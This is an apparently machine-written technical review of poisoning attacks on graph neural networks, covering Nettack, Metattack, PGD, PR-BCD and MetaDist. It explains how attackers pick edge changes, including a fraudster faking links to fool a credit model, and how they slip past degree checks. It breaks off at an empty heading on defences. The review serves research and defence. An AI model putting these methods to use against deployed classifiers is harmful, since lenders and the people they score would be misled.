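# Poisoning attacks on graph neural networks, and defences that clean the graph before learning

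## Node classification on graphs and what it means to poison one

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, users who befriend one another, or accounts that send one another money. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes these models as the default for data with relational structure and lists fraud detection and cybersecurity among their uses. The most common task is node classification, which means predicting the class of every node when only some nodes are labelled. The model combines each node's data with its neighbours' data, so an attacker who adds a few false links before training can make it misclassify nodes whose own data are unchanged. Researchers call this a poisoning attack.

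### A citation network and the model that reads it

The usual example is a citation network, where each node is a paper, each edge is a citation and the class is the paper's topic. Much of this research starts with Cora, which has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven topics. Two matrices describe the graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, and an entry is 1 if either paper cites the other and 0 otherwise. Most researchers ignore the direction of the citation, so the matrix is symmetric and each link appears in it twice. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and, in Cora, 1,433 columns that record which words the paper uses. The standard split has only 20 labelled papers per topic for training, 140 in all, or about 5 percent of the graph.

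The graph convolutional network, or GCN, comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, and it remains the undefended model against which researchers compare defences. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is simply $X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and all nodes share it. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, so that a paper's own words enter its own average. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of degrees, where the degree $\tilde{d}_i$ of node $i$ is its number of neighbours plus one for the self-link. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.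 Written for a single node, the layer is a weighted sum over the node itself and its neighbours:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right).$$

The fraction is the degree normalisation, and it matters for attacks. A paper with two links has degree 3. A neighbour that also has two links enters the sum with weight 1/3, the same as the paper itself, while a neighbour with 99 links enters with a weight of about 0.06. If an attacker links the paper to an unrelated one that also had two links, both degrees rise to 4, and the unrelated paper's words get a weight of 1/4, the same as the paper's own.

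Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and end with a softmax, a function that turns each node's scores into probabilities over the topics. Training adjusts the weights to fit only the labelled nodes. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on its neighbours and their neighbours, so an attacker can affect it from two steps away.

Without the adjacency matrix, a GCN is an ordinary neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that receives node features and no edges. Kipf and Welling compared the two on three citation graphs. On Cora, the GCN classified 81.5 percent of test papers correctly and the MLP 55.1 percent. The figures were 70.3 and 46.5 percent on Citeseer, and 79.0 and 71.4 percent on PubMed. Because no change to the edges can affect the MLP, it is a useful baseline for everything that follows. If a defended graph model scores below the MLP on a poisoned graph, its user would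 have done better to ignore the edges.

How much the links help, however, depends on how many nodes are labelled. In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained on 48 percent of PubMed's nodes, and the GCN reached 88.5 percent accuracy against 87.8 percent for the MLP, which ignores the links. With that many labels, a defence that fully restores the GCN's accuracy after an attack does little better than an MLP.

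### Why averaging over neighbours helps

Averaging works on citation graphs because papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. This tendency is called homophily, and its standard measure is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, which is 0.81 for Cora. The opposite tendency, where most edges join nodes of different classes, is called heterophily.

Ma and colleagues worked out when averaging beats the raw features in a simplified setting. Their graph has two classes. Any two nodes of the same class have a link with probability $p$ and any two of different classes with probability $q$, and each node's features are its class mean plus random noise. Averaging over neighbours then has two effects. It pulls the class means closer together, by a factor of $|p-q|/(p+q)$, because every average now includes some members of the other class. It also shrinks the noise, by the square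 root of the number of neighbours. A linear classifier gains when the loss of noise outweighs the loss of separation, which happens when

$$\deg(i) > \left(\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right)^2 .$$

If nine links in ten stay within the class, the threshold is about 1.6 neighbours, so a node with two already benefits from averaging. At six in ten, a node needs more than 25 neighbours, and at five in ten averaging doesn't help any node. False links between classes lower this share for the nodes they touch. A typical paper in a citation graph has only a handful of links, so a few false ones can be enough to stop averaging from helping.

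Homophily is not strictly necessary, though. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs where only about a fifth of links stay within a class, Ma and colleagues found that a tuned GCN beat the MLP by about 20 points. They also added cross-topic links to Cora. When the links added to each topic followed a fixed pattern specific to that topic, accuracy fell at first and then recovered, reaching 86 percent at a homophily of 0.25, higher than on the original graph. When they added the links at random, accuracy only fell. A link between classes therefore hurts a GCN only if it makes the neighbourhoods of different classes look alike, so a defence that treats every link between dissimilar nodes as suspect can flag harmless ones.

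### Before training or after it

A poisoning attack on such a model changes the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered graph. In an evasion attack, the model has already been trained on the clean graph and its weights stay fixed, so the attacker alters only the graph on which it makes predictions. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) covers both cases with one formula, changing only whether training uses the original graph or the altered one. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how the model will train on the changes.

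Poisoning is also a more natural threat than an attack on a trained model in the usual set-up. On Cora, the unlabelled papers, including the test papers, are in the graph during training. Their words and links are used in the averaging, and only their labels are missing. This is called transductive learning; in inductive learning, the test nodes arrive after training. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced the study of adversarial attacks on graphs with node features in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They pointed out that assuming fixed weights is unrealistic in the transductive case, because changing the test nodes also changes the training data.

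*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed that a defender can trivially defeat evasion attacks in the transductive setting by storing the clean training graph and using it in place of whatever graph arrives at test time. Predictions then never change, and clean accuracy is unaffected. This is not a real defence, but existing methods can come close to doing the same thing. Gosch and colleagues re-examined an earlier GCN trained on freshly attacked graphs, a method known as adversarial training. Most of its gain came from a separate step, in which a first model predicted labels for the test nodes on the clean graph and the final model trained on those predicted labels. A more flexible model trained the same way kept almost constant accuracy under severe attack on Cora, essentially by memorising which features went with which predicted label.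 *EvA* (2025), which presents an evolutionary search for attacks, also warns that the transductive setting gives a false sense of robustness.

The trick fails against poisoning because the defender has no clean graph to store, unless an older copy survives somewhere. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between evasion and poisoning. They consider evasion mainly of interest for inductive learning and poisoning for transductive learning, but they test every defence under both. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) also scores the same seven attacks separately under each. An accuracy figure for a "robust" model means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured under evasion or poisoning.

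### A fraudster, and what the fraudster knows

A lender might score customers with a graph neural network in which nodes are customers and edges are transactions or declared connections, retraining the model on the whole graph at regular intervals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how a fraudster could fake connections with several customers of good credit. A few small payments might be enough. At the next retraining, the fraudster's neighbourhood average looks like that of a reliable borrower, although the fraudster's own record has not improved. The example is plausible but remains an illustration, since most published tests use citation networks and only a few use simulated fraud data.

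The fraudster wants one node misclassified, which makes this a targeted, or local, attack. It is also a direct attack, because the false links touch the target itself. Zügner and colleagues also describe an influencer attack, in which the fraudster hijacks other people's accounts and manipulates them to change the prediction for an account outside the fraudster's control. This is possible only because predictions depend on neighbours. In the experiments that Jin and colleagues review, influencer attacks do less damage than direct attacks with the same number of changes. An untargeted, or global, attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set, as a saboteur or a rival of the lender might want.

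How much the attacker knows is a separate matter. Jin and colleagues use three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters, the graph and the labels.
- In a gray-box attack, the parameters are hidden, but the attacker has the training labels and can train a surrogate model, a stand-in on which to work out the attack.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither parameters nor labels, and works from the graph, the features and perhaps the model's answers to queries.

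Usage varies between papers. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) applies "black-box" to an attacker who may have the graph and the training labels, which Jin and colleagues would call gray-box. Checking what the attacker has in a given experiment is safer than relying on the term.

A real fraudster would rarely have white-box knowledge. Mujkanovic and colleagues assume it anyway because an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so the strongest attack gives the most accurate estimate. They acknowledge that weaker attackers matter for security in practice.

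### The budget

Without a limit the attacker could simply replace the graph, so every threat model includes a budget, written $\Delta$. Zügner and colleagues count the altered feature entries and the altered links together:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right| \;+\; \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| \;\le\; \Delta ,$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the matrices after the attack and the condition $u<v$ makes each undirected link count once. Most later work leaves the features alone and gives the budget as a percentage of all links. In the version of Cora that Jin and colleagues attacked, with 5,069 links, 5 percent comes to 253 changes. Metattack, a widely used untargeted poisoning attack, spent them on 226 insertions and 27 deletions. For a targeted attack the natural unit is the target's own degree, and Mujkanovic and colleagues allow as many changes as the node has links.

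Limiting an attack to a percentage of a graph's links can still allow large changes around individual nodes. Cora-ML has 7,981 links and an average degree of 5.68, so a 5 percent limit allows 399 changes, enough to overwhelm the neighbourhoods of dozens of papers. (Gosch and colleagues give 798, apparently counting each link in both directions.) Gosch and colleagues object that the limit applies only to the total, while predictions are made node by node, and they add a cap on changes per node. Zügner and colleagues worried that an attack within its budget might still be conspicuous, so they also rejected changes that noticeably altered the graph's degree distribution.

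### The graphs that recur

Six graphs account for a large part of the evidence.

| Graph | A node is | Nodes | Links | Data on each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | a paper | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 word entries |
| Cora-ML | a paper | 2,810 | 7,981 | word entries |
| Citeseer | a paper | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 word entries |
| PubMed | a paper | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 word entries |
| Polblogs | a political blog | 1,222 | 16,714 | none |
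| ogbn-arxiv | a computer science preprint | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 numbers from word embeddings |

The sizes of Cora-ML and Polblogs are for the largest connected component, the biggest part of the graph in which every node can reach every other. Attack papers often reduce the other graphs to this component too, which leaves Citeseer with 2,110 nodes and either 3,757 links (Zügner and colleagues) or 3,668 (Jin and colleagues). Studies also differ in the share of nodes they label for training. Kipf and Welling used 20 papers per topic, Jin and colleagues 10 percent of all nodes, and Ma and colleagues 48 percent. Accuracies on Citeseer from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

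Unlike the other datasets, Polblogs has no node features, so the MLP and any defence that compares the features of linked nodes have no input to use. Jin and colleagues report that a GCN classifies 95.8 percent of the blogs correctly on the clean graph from the links alone.

The largest of the six, ogbn-arxiv, comes from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection meant to move the field beyond very small graphs. The task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas, with papers up to 2017 used for training and papers from 2019 onwards for testing. On this split the GCN scores 71.7 percent and the MLP 55.5. The graph's size also makes it harder for an attacker to score every pair of papers that a false link could join. Cora has fewer than four million such pairs, and an attacker with a good computer can score them all, but ogbn-arxiv has more than fourteen billion.

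## How attackers choose which edges to change

A poisoning attacker picks changes whose effect appears only after someone else has trained a model on them. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Written as a maximisation, it is

$$\max_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X)\big).$$

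Here $A'$ is the altered adjacency matrix, $\Phi(A)$ is the set of matrices within the attacker's budget, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The condition on the right represents the defender's training run. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ measures how badly the trained model does on the nodes the attacker cares about.

No attacker can find the most damaging set of changes exactly. With a 5 percent budget on Cora, or 253 changes, there are more than $10^{1100}$ graphs to choose from, and measuring the damage from any one of them exactly takes a full training run. Even finding the best single change would take 3.7 million runs, one per pair of papers. A link is also either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it slightly and follow the gradient, as most optimisation in machine learning does. An attacker who wants to lower test accuracy also doesn't have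 the test labels and must use some substitute for them.

### Nettack

Nettack, the targeted attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the repeated training runs by training a surrogate model once, on the clean graph, and then freezing its weights. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity. Its two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $\hat{A}$ is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix. For a target node $v_0$ with original class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker tries to maximise

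$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0c}-\big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}},$$

the lead of the best wrong class over the original one. Once this number is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Nettack searches greedily. It computes what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after each permitted flip, which adds a missing link or deletes an existing one, though Nettack can also alter the words on a node. It then makes the best flip and repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. Evaluating every flip is computationally feasible because flipping links doesn't change $XW$, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters. That row is zero outside the target's two-step neighbourhood, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of its entries in constant time.

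### One choice by hand

A toy graph shows what such a score measures. To keep the arithmetic short, take a linear model with one layer, so that the scores are $\hat{A}XW$, and two topics, neural networks and theory. Suppose the trained $W$ merely counts words, so that a paper's score for a topic is the number of its words typical of that topic. Let $c_j$ be paper $j$'s neural-network words minus its theory words. The classification margin of a neural-network paper $t$, meaning its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one, is then

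$$m_t=\sum_{j}\frac{c_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_j}},$$

where the sum runs over $t$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde d$ is the number of links plus one.

Say $t$ has $c_t=1$ and links to two papers, $a$ and $b$, which also have $c=1$ and two links each. All three degrees are 3, all three weights are 1/3, and the margin is 1. The model gives the right topic a probability of 0.73.

Now the attacker links $t$ to a theory paper $p$ with $c_p=-4$ and two links of its own. The degrees of $t$ and $p$ rise to 4. The weight on $t$'s own words falls to 1/4, the weights on $a$ and $b$ fall to $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.289$, and $p$ enters with weight 1/4. The new margin is $0.25+0.577-1=-0.17$, the probability of the right topic falls to 0.46, and the model misclassifies $t$. Other single changes do much less:

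| Change | Margin after | Margin predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – |
| Link $t$ to theory paper $p$ ($c=-4$, 2 links) | −0.17 | −0.56 |
| Link $t$ to theory paper $q$ ($c=-6$, 23 links) | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Link $t$ to neural-network paper $r$ ($c=1$, 2 links) | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Delete the link between $t$ and $a$ | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Paper $q$ has more theory words than $p$ but does less damage, because $q$'s 23 links reduce its weight to 1/10. Deleting a good link has little effect, since the remaining neighbour and the target's own words still agree.

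The estimates in the last column come from treating a link as a number that can take any value, measuring the slope (gradient) of the margin on the current graph and extending it by one whole link. In this example the gradient ranks the changes correctly but gives the wrong sizes for their effects. On Cora-ML, Zügner and colleagues found cases where even its sign was wrong. Nettack avoids the problem by computing each score exactly, but only for the surrogate.

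Nettack limits changes to the degree distribution by fitting a power law to the degrees of the clean graph, the altered graph and the two pooled together, and rejecting any flip that pushes a likelihood-ratio statistic above 0.004. Two samples from the same distribution would exceed that value 95 percent of the time, so the test is strict. But it doesn't seem to offer protection, since Zügner and Günnemann report that the same rule did not significantly limit their own attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped the rule, arguing that the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many and has no clear relation to the classes of individual nodes.

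To test Nettack, Zügner and colleagues allowed two more changes than the target had links, and retrained the victim model on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90 percent of the targets correctly before the attack and 1 percent after it. Adding the same number of random links to nodes of other classes left 61 percent correct. The attack also worked against DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from random walks and uses neither features nor a GCN. Its share of correctly classified targets fell from 82 to 2 percent. So for a single target, the frozen linear surrogate predicts a retrained model's behaviour well enough to guide the attack.

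### Metattack

To lower accuracy across the whole test set, an attacker gains a great deal by taking the training run into account. Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack does this by treating the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting that one chooses before training, and asking how the loss after training depends on it. Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$. Each step uses the graph, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on $A$ through every step, and the chain rule gives

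$$\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}=\nabla_f\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\cdot\big[\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}+\nabla_{\theta_T}f_{\theta_T}\cdot\nabla_A\theta_T\big],$$

$$\nabla_A\theta_{t+1}=\nabla_A\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_A\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}.$$

The term $\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}$ is the effect of a link on the predictions with the weights held fixed, which is all an evasion attacker needs. The term with $\nabla_A\theta_T$ is the effect of the link on the weights themselves. The whole expression is the meta-gradient. One round of the attack then goes as follows:

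1. Start a surrogate from random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes by differentiating back through all the steps.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have a link, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
4. Flip the one pair with the highest score that respects the limits, and begin again.

On Cora-ML a 5 percent budget therefore costs 399 training runs, where an exact search for just the first change would cost millions.

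The attacker doesn't have the test labels, but can instead maximise the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model which cannot fit its training data will generalise badly. The attacker can also train a model on the clean graph, predict the missing labels and maximise the loss against those predictions. With 5 percent of the links changed, the version with predicted labels raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6 to 24.5 percent, while the version that uses only the labelled nodes raised it to 22.0 percent. Using the true test labels instead of predicted ones raised it to only 21.0 percent.

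Two further results show that much of the damage comes through the weights. When Zügner and Günnemann used a gradient that treated the weights as fixed, the error rose to just 17.2 percent. They also trained weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and on a copy with 25 percent of its links changed, then swapped them. The weights from the clean graph still classified about 83 percent of nodes correctly on the poisoned graph, against 85 percent on the clean one. The weights from the poisoned graph classified only about half correctly, even on the clean graph. The attack had led the model to learn bad weights, so repairing the graph only after training would help a defender little.

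### Projected gradient descent and Meta-PGD

Both attacks so far commit to one flip at a time and never take one back. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead optimise all the flips together with projected gradient descent, or PGD. They give every pair of nodes a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the degree to which the attacker flips that pair. The relaxed graph is

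$$A'=A+(\bar{A}-A)\circ S,$$

where $S$ holds these numbers, $\bar{A}$ has a 1 for every missing link, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A missing link can thus rise from 0 towards 1 and an existing one fall from 1 towards 0. Because $S$ is continuous, ordinary gradient steps apply.

After each step the numbers usually add up to more than the budget, so the attack projects them back by subtracting the same amount $\mu$ from each and clipping the results to between 0 and 1, with $\mu$ chosen so that the total equals the budget. For example, if the budget is one flip and the numbers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, $\mu$ is about 0.27 and the numbers become 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. At the end the attack treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random graphs from them and keeps the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

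PGD works well against a GCN with fixed weights. With 5 percent of Cora's links changed, Xu and colleagues raised the error from 18.2 to 28.0 percent, while a greedy attack reached 25.2. For poisoning, they proposed alternating between updates to the weights and updates to the flips. They reported results similar to Metattack's, but cautioned that the retrained weights might be suboptimal. Mujkanovic and colleagues state that this alternating scheme is weaker than computing an evasion attack and training on the altered graph. More recently, in *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) trained a GCN from scratch on a Cora graph that PGD had altered using cross-entropy as the attack loss. The GCN scored 83.7 percent, slightly above the 82.8 percent on the clean graph.

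Meta-PGD, from Mujkanovic and colleagues, keeps the fractional flips and the projection but replaces the fixed-weight gradient with the meta-gradient, so every iteration trains a model on the relaxed graph and differentiates through that training. Because no flip is final until the last step, the attack can drop one that looked good early on. Starting from no changes can leave the attack stuck, so Mujkanovic and colleagues start it from the result of another attack, and they draw 100 candidate graphs at the end. They found that it was often stronger than Metattack. The greedy method is still more convenient in one way, because a single run with a large budget also yields the attack for every smaller budget.

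### Graphs too large for a full matrix

PGD and the meta-gradient attacks need a gradient for every pair of nodes, so they quickly run out of memory on large graphs. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, estimate that the full adjacency matrix of ogbn-arxiv would take about 115 gigabytes, although its existing links fit into 23 megabytes. For a product graph with 2.4 million nodes, the full matrix would take 24 terabytes.

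Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) draws a random block of node pairs, gives each pair a flip value of zero and runs PGD on that block alone. After each projection, many values have fallen back to zero, and the attack replaces those pairs with new random ones. If fewer than half have reached zero, it replaces the half with the lowest values. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs, fine-tunes the values of those it has and samples the final graph. Memory use grows with the size of the block rather than with the square of the number of nodes.

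On a large graph, most node pairs never enter a block, but this seems to weaken the attack only a little. On Cora-ML, with a 10 percent budget against a trained GCN, PR-BCD cut accuracy from 82.7 to 64.5 percent, and full PGD cut it to 66.2 percent. On ogbn-arxiv, training and attacking the model took under two minutes in total. On the product graph, changing about 2 percent of the links pushed accuracy below 60 percent, roughly what an MLP achieves there.

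Those are evasion results, since Geisler and colleagues hold the weights fixed. They also tested poisoning for single targets by training a new model on the graph produced by the evasion attack. On ogbn-arxiv, changing a number of edges equal to half of the target's links flipped the predictions for 99 percent of targets. There is no comparable evidence for global poisoning at this scale. Unrolling the training run for such an attack would bring back much of the memory use.

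### Why the attack loss matters

An untargeted attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a smooth substitute. Cross-entropy, the loss used in training, is a poor one. It equals $-\log q$ for a node whose correct class the model gives probability $q$, so it keeps growing as $q$ approaches zero. The attack therefore keeps changing edges to affect nodes that the model already misclassifies, which changes no predictions.

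Geisler and colleagues found that when an attack on PubMed could change 1 percent of the links, cross-entropy used much of that budget on nodes that were already misclassified. On large graphs, they often saw the loss rise while accuracy stayed the same. They argued that a better loss should not reward the attack for pushing nodes that are already misclassified, and that among correctly classified nodes it should favour those closest to the decision boundary, which are the easiest to flip.

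The Carlini-Wagner loss, which researchers borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, meets only the first requirement. It stops at misclassification but is indifferent between a node on the edge and one the model is sure of, so it can spend the whole budget on confident nodes and flip none of them. Restricting cross-entropy to the correctly classified nodes meets both, at least with two classes, and in a greedy attack on PubMed it doubled the loss of accuracy. With PGD it hardly helped. A node that crosses the boundary drops out of the gradient, the projection then shrinks its flips, and it slips back. For PGD, Geisler and colleagues therefore use the tanh margin,

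$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq c^*}z_c-z_{c^*}\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is the right class. Its slope is steepest at the boundary and flattens on both sides, so the attack pushes a node somewhat past the boundary and then leaves it alone.

An attacker with a single target doesn't have to divide the budget among several, so Mujkanovic and colleagues use the plain margin between the scores. They reject cross-entropy here too, because a higher value doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

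### MetaDist

Peng and Xu apply the same reasoning to poisoning. They argue that, besides its cross-entropy loss, Metattack has two weaknesses in its predicted labels. The labels are hard, so a node the surrogate classified with low confidence counts as much as one it classified with high confidence. They are also fixed at the start, while the attack keeps changing the graph.

Their attack, MetaDist, uses two models. The teacher is a surrogate trained on the clean graph, and it gives every unlabelled node a full set of class probabilities $p$. The student is a surrogate trained afresh on the poisoned graph in each round, and it gives probabilities $q$. The attack flips the link that most increases the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

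$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero when student and teacher agree. After each round, the teacher takes a single training step using the student's gradient, so that it adapts to the altered graph without turning into a copy of the student.

The order of the two distributions matters because the ordinary KL divergence, which swaps $P$ and $Q$, has its largest gradients on lost nodes, as cross-entropy does. The table uses the gradient formulas to give the total size of the gradient with respect to the class scores, for a node with two possible classes. The teacher gives the right class a probability of 0.95, and the student's probability for that class takes three values.

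| Attack loss | 0.9 (safe) | 0.5 (undecided) | 0.01 (lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Ordinary KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.88 |
| Negative probability | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Tanh margin | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.13 | 1.47 | 0.15 |

An earlier attack called GraD uses the negative probability, $-q$, as its loss. This loss also concentrates on undecided nodes, but more weakly than reverse KL. Peng and Xu attribute part of MetaDist's advantage to its larger gradients. That explanation is incomplete, because a greedy attack only compares links with one another, so making every gradient larger by the same factor would not change its choices. Their other explanation, that reverse KL rewards the attack for making the student confident in a wrong class, has more direct support. On Cora and Polblogs, the errors MetaDist caused clustered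 near full confidence, while those GraD caused mostly had confidence between 0.4 and 0.7.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of a GCN trained on each poisoned graph, with 5 percent of the links changed and 10 percent of the nodes labelled.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 83.7 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 85.7 |
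| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

Most of MetaDist's gain comes from its loss function. With ordinary KL divergence in its place, accuracy on Cora was 75.0 percent, about the same as under Metattack, while removing the adaptive teacher raised accuracy only from 67.2 to 68.4 percent. The advantage shrinks when the victim model differs from the surrogate. Against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, MetaDist left 78.6 percent accuracy on Cora and the best earlier attack left 79.6. If a defence paper from before 2023 reports robustness to "Metattack at 5 percent", the defence was therefore tested against a much weaker attack than is now possible with the same budget.

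### Attacks without labels

All these attacks use the training labels. An attacker who has only the links can target the node embeddings, the vectors that methods such as DeepWalk learn from the graph alone. *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses the known result that DeepWalk and a similar method, LINE, in effect factorise a matrix computed from the adjacency matrix. The optimality conditions of that factorisation give the derivative of each embedding with respect to each link, so the attacker does not have to unroll the training run. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent on a weighted adjacency matrix to find the links to add or delete.

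To make two nodes $i$ and $j$ look alike, the attack mostly linked $i$ to the neighbours of $j$ and $j$ to the neighbours of $i$. When it could not change either node's links, it linked their neighbours to one another. The experiments show that an attacker without labels can move embeddings at will. They measured link prediction, the task of guessing missing links, so they do not show how much node classification would suffer.

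### The traces attacks leave

These methods follow gradients or scores rather than an explicit rule, so researchers have studied their output to see what damaging changes look like. Most of the changes are insertions. In *FocusedCleaner*, Zhu, Tong and colleagues (2022) ran Metattack on Cora with a 10 percent budget, and it inserted 495 links and deleted 11. When they removed the inserted links one by one, the GCN's accuracy rose to about its level on the clean graph. Almost all of the damage therefore came from the added links, and a defender who could find them would not need to restore the deleted ones.

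The inserted links mostly join nodes of different classes. Zügner and Günnemann broke down Metattack's changes on Cora-ML:

| Share of all changes (%) | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Deletions | 15.3 | 3.9 |

The endpoints also tend to have dissimilar features. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, this observation motivated one of the first defences. The two patterns go together because papers on different topics use different words. The tendency towards low-degree nodes is weaker. Zügner and Günnemann found only a slight preference for linking low-degree nodes that were far apart in the graph, and no clear separation between the attack's links and ordinary ones. As the toy example shows, such a preference arises because a neighbour with few links gets more weight in the average.

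Meta-gradient attacks also concentrate on edges with one labelled node, far more than PGD does. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, counted about 182 changes by Metattack on Citeseer, and in all but five of them exactly one of the two nodes was labelled. PGD made about two thirds of its changes between unlabelled nodes. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the meta-gradient that runs through the surrogate's weights, because the training loss covers only labelled nodes. When they froze those weights, the share of changes between unlabelled nodes rose. Their attack, Metacon, adds a training loss that covers all nodes. In Peng and Xu's comparison, Metacon beat Metattack on three graphs but not on Cora, so the concentration on labelled nodes weakens Metattack modestly at most.

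There is also a trace in the spectrum, the set of eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. The largest eigenvalues describe the broad communities of the graph, and the many small ones, its high-frequency part, describe detail that fits no community. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that another early defence rests on the observation that Nettack's changes disproportionately affect the high-frequency part. A standard approximation explains why. Adding a link between nodes $u$ and $v$ changes the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, whose eigenvector is $x_k$, by about

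$$\Delta\lambda_k\approx 2\,x_k(u)\,x_k(v).$$

A leading eigenvector usually has large entries for the well-connected members of one community and entries near zero elsewhere. If a new link joins nodes $u$ and $v$ from different communities, or if either node has few links, the product of their entries is close to zero and the large eigenvalues hardly change. The squares of all the eigenvalues add up to twice the number of links, so each new link raises that sum by 2. When the large eigenvalues hardly change, nearly all of this increase comes from the small ones.

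Most of these traces involve homophily. In the simplified model of Ma and colleagues, a node needs more than $1/(2h-1)^2$ neighbours for averaging to help, where $h$ is the share of its links that stay within the class. A paper with four links, all within its topic, has a threshold of 1, so averaging helps. Adding two links to another topic lowers $h$ to 2/3 and raises the threshold to 9. The paper then has only six neighbours, so averaging does more harm than good. An attacker who only deleted links would have to remove three of the original four just to reach the break-even point. A paper with 40 links, all within its topic, would need 32 false ones before averaging stopped helping, so a small budget of changes does more damage to nodes with few links.

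Breaking homophily explains only part of an attack's damage. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a simple rule that deletes random links within classes and adds random links between them. Although the rule used the true label of every node, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only from 16.6 to 18.0 percent, while Metattack raised it to 24.5 percent. The choice of cross-class links therefore matters a great deal, but Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes the chosen ones so destructive. The pattern of changes also depends on the model under attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deletions became disproportionately useful against some defended models, as did links to high-degree nodes against another.

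## Cleaning the graph with fixed rules or joint training

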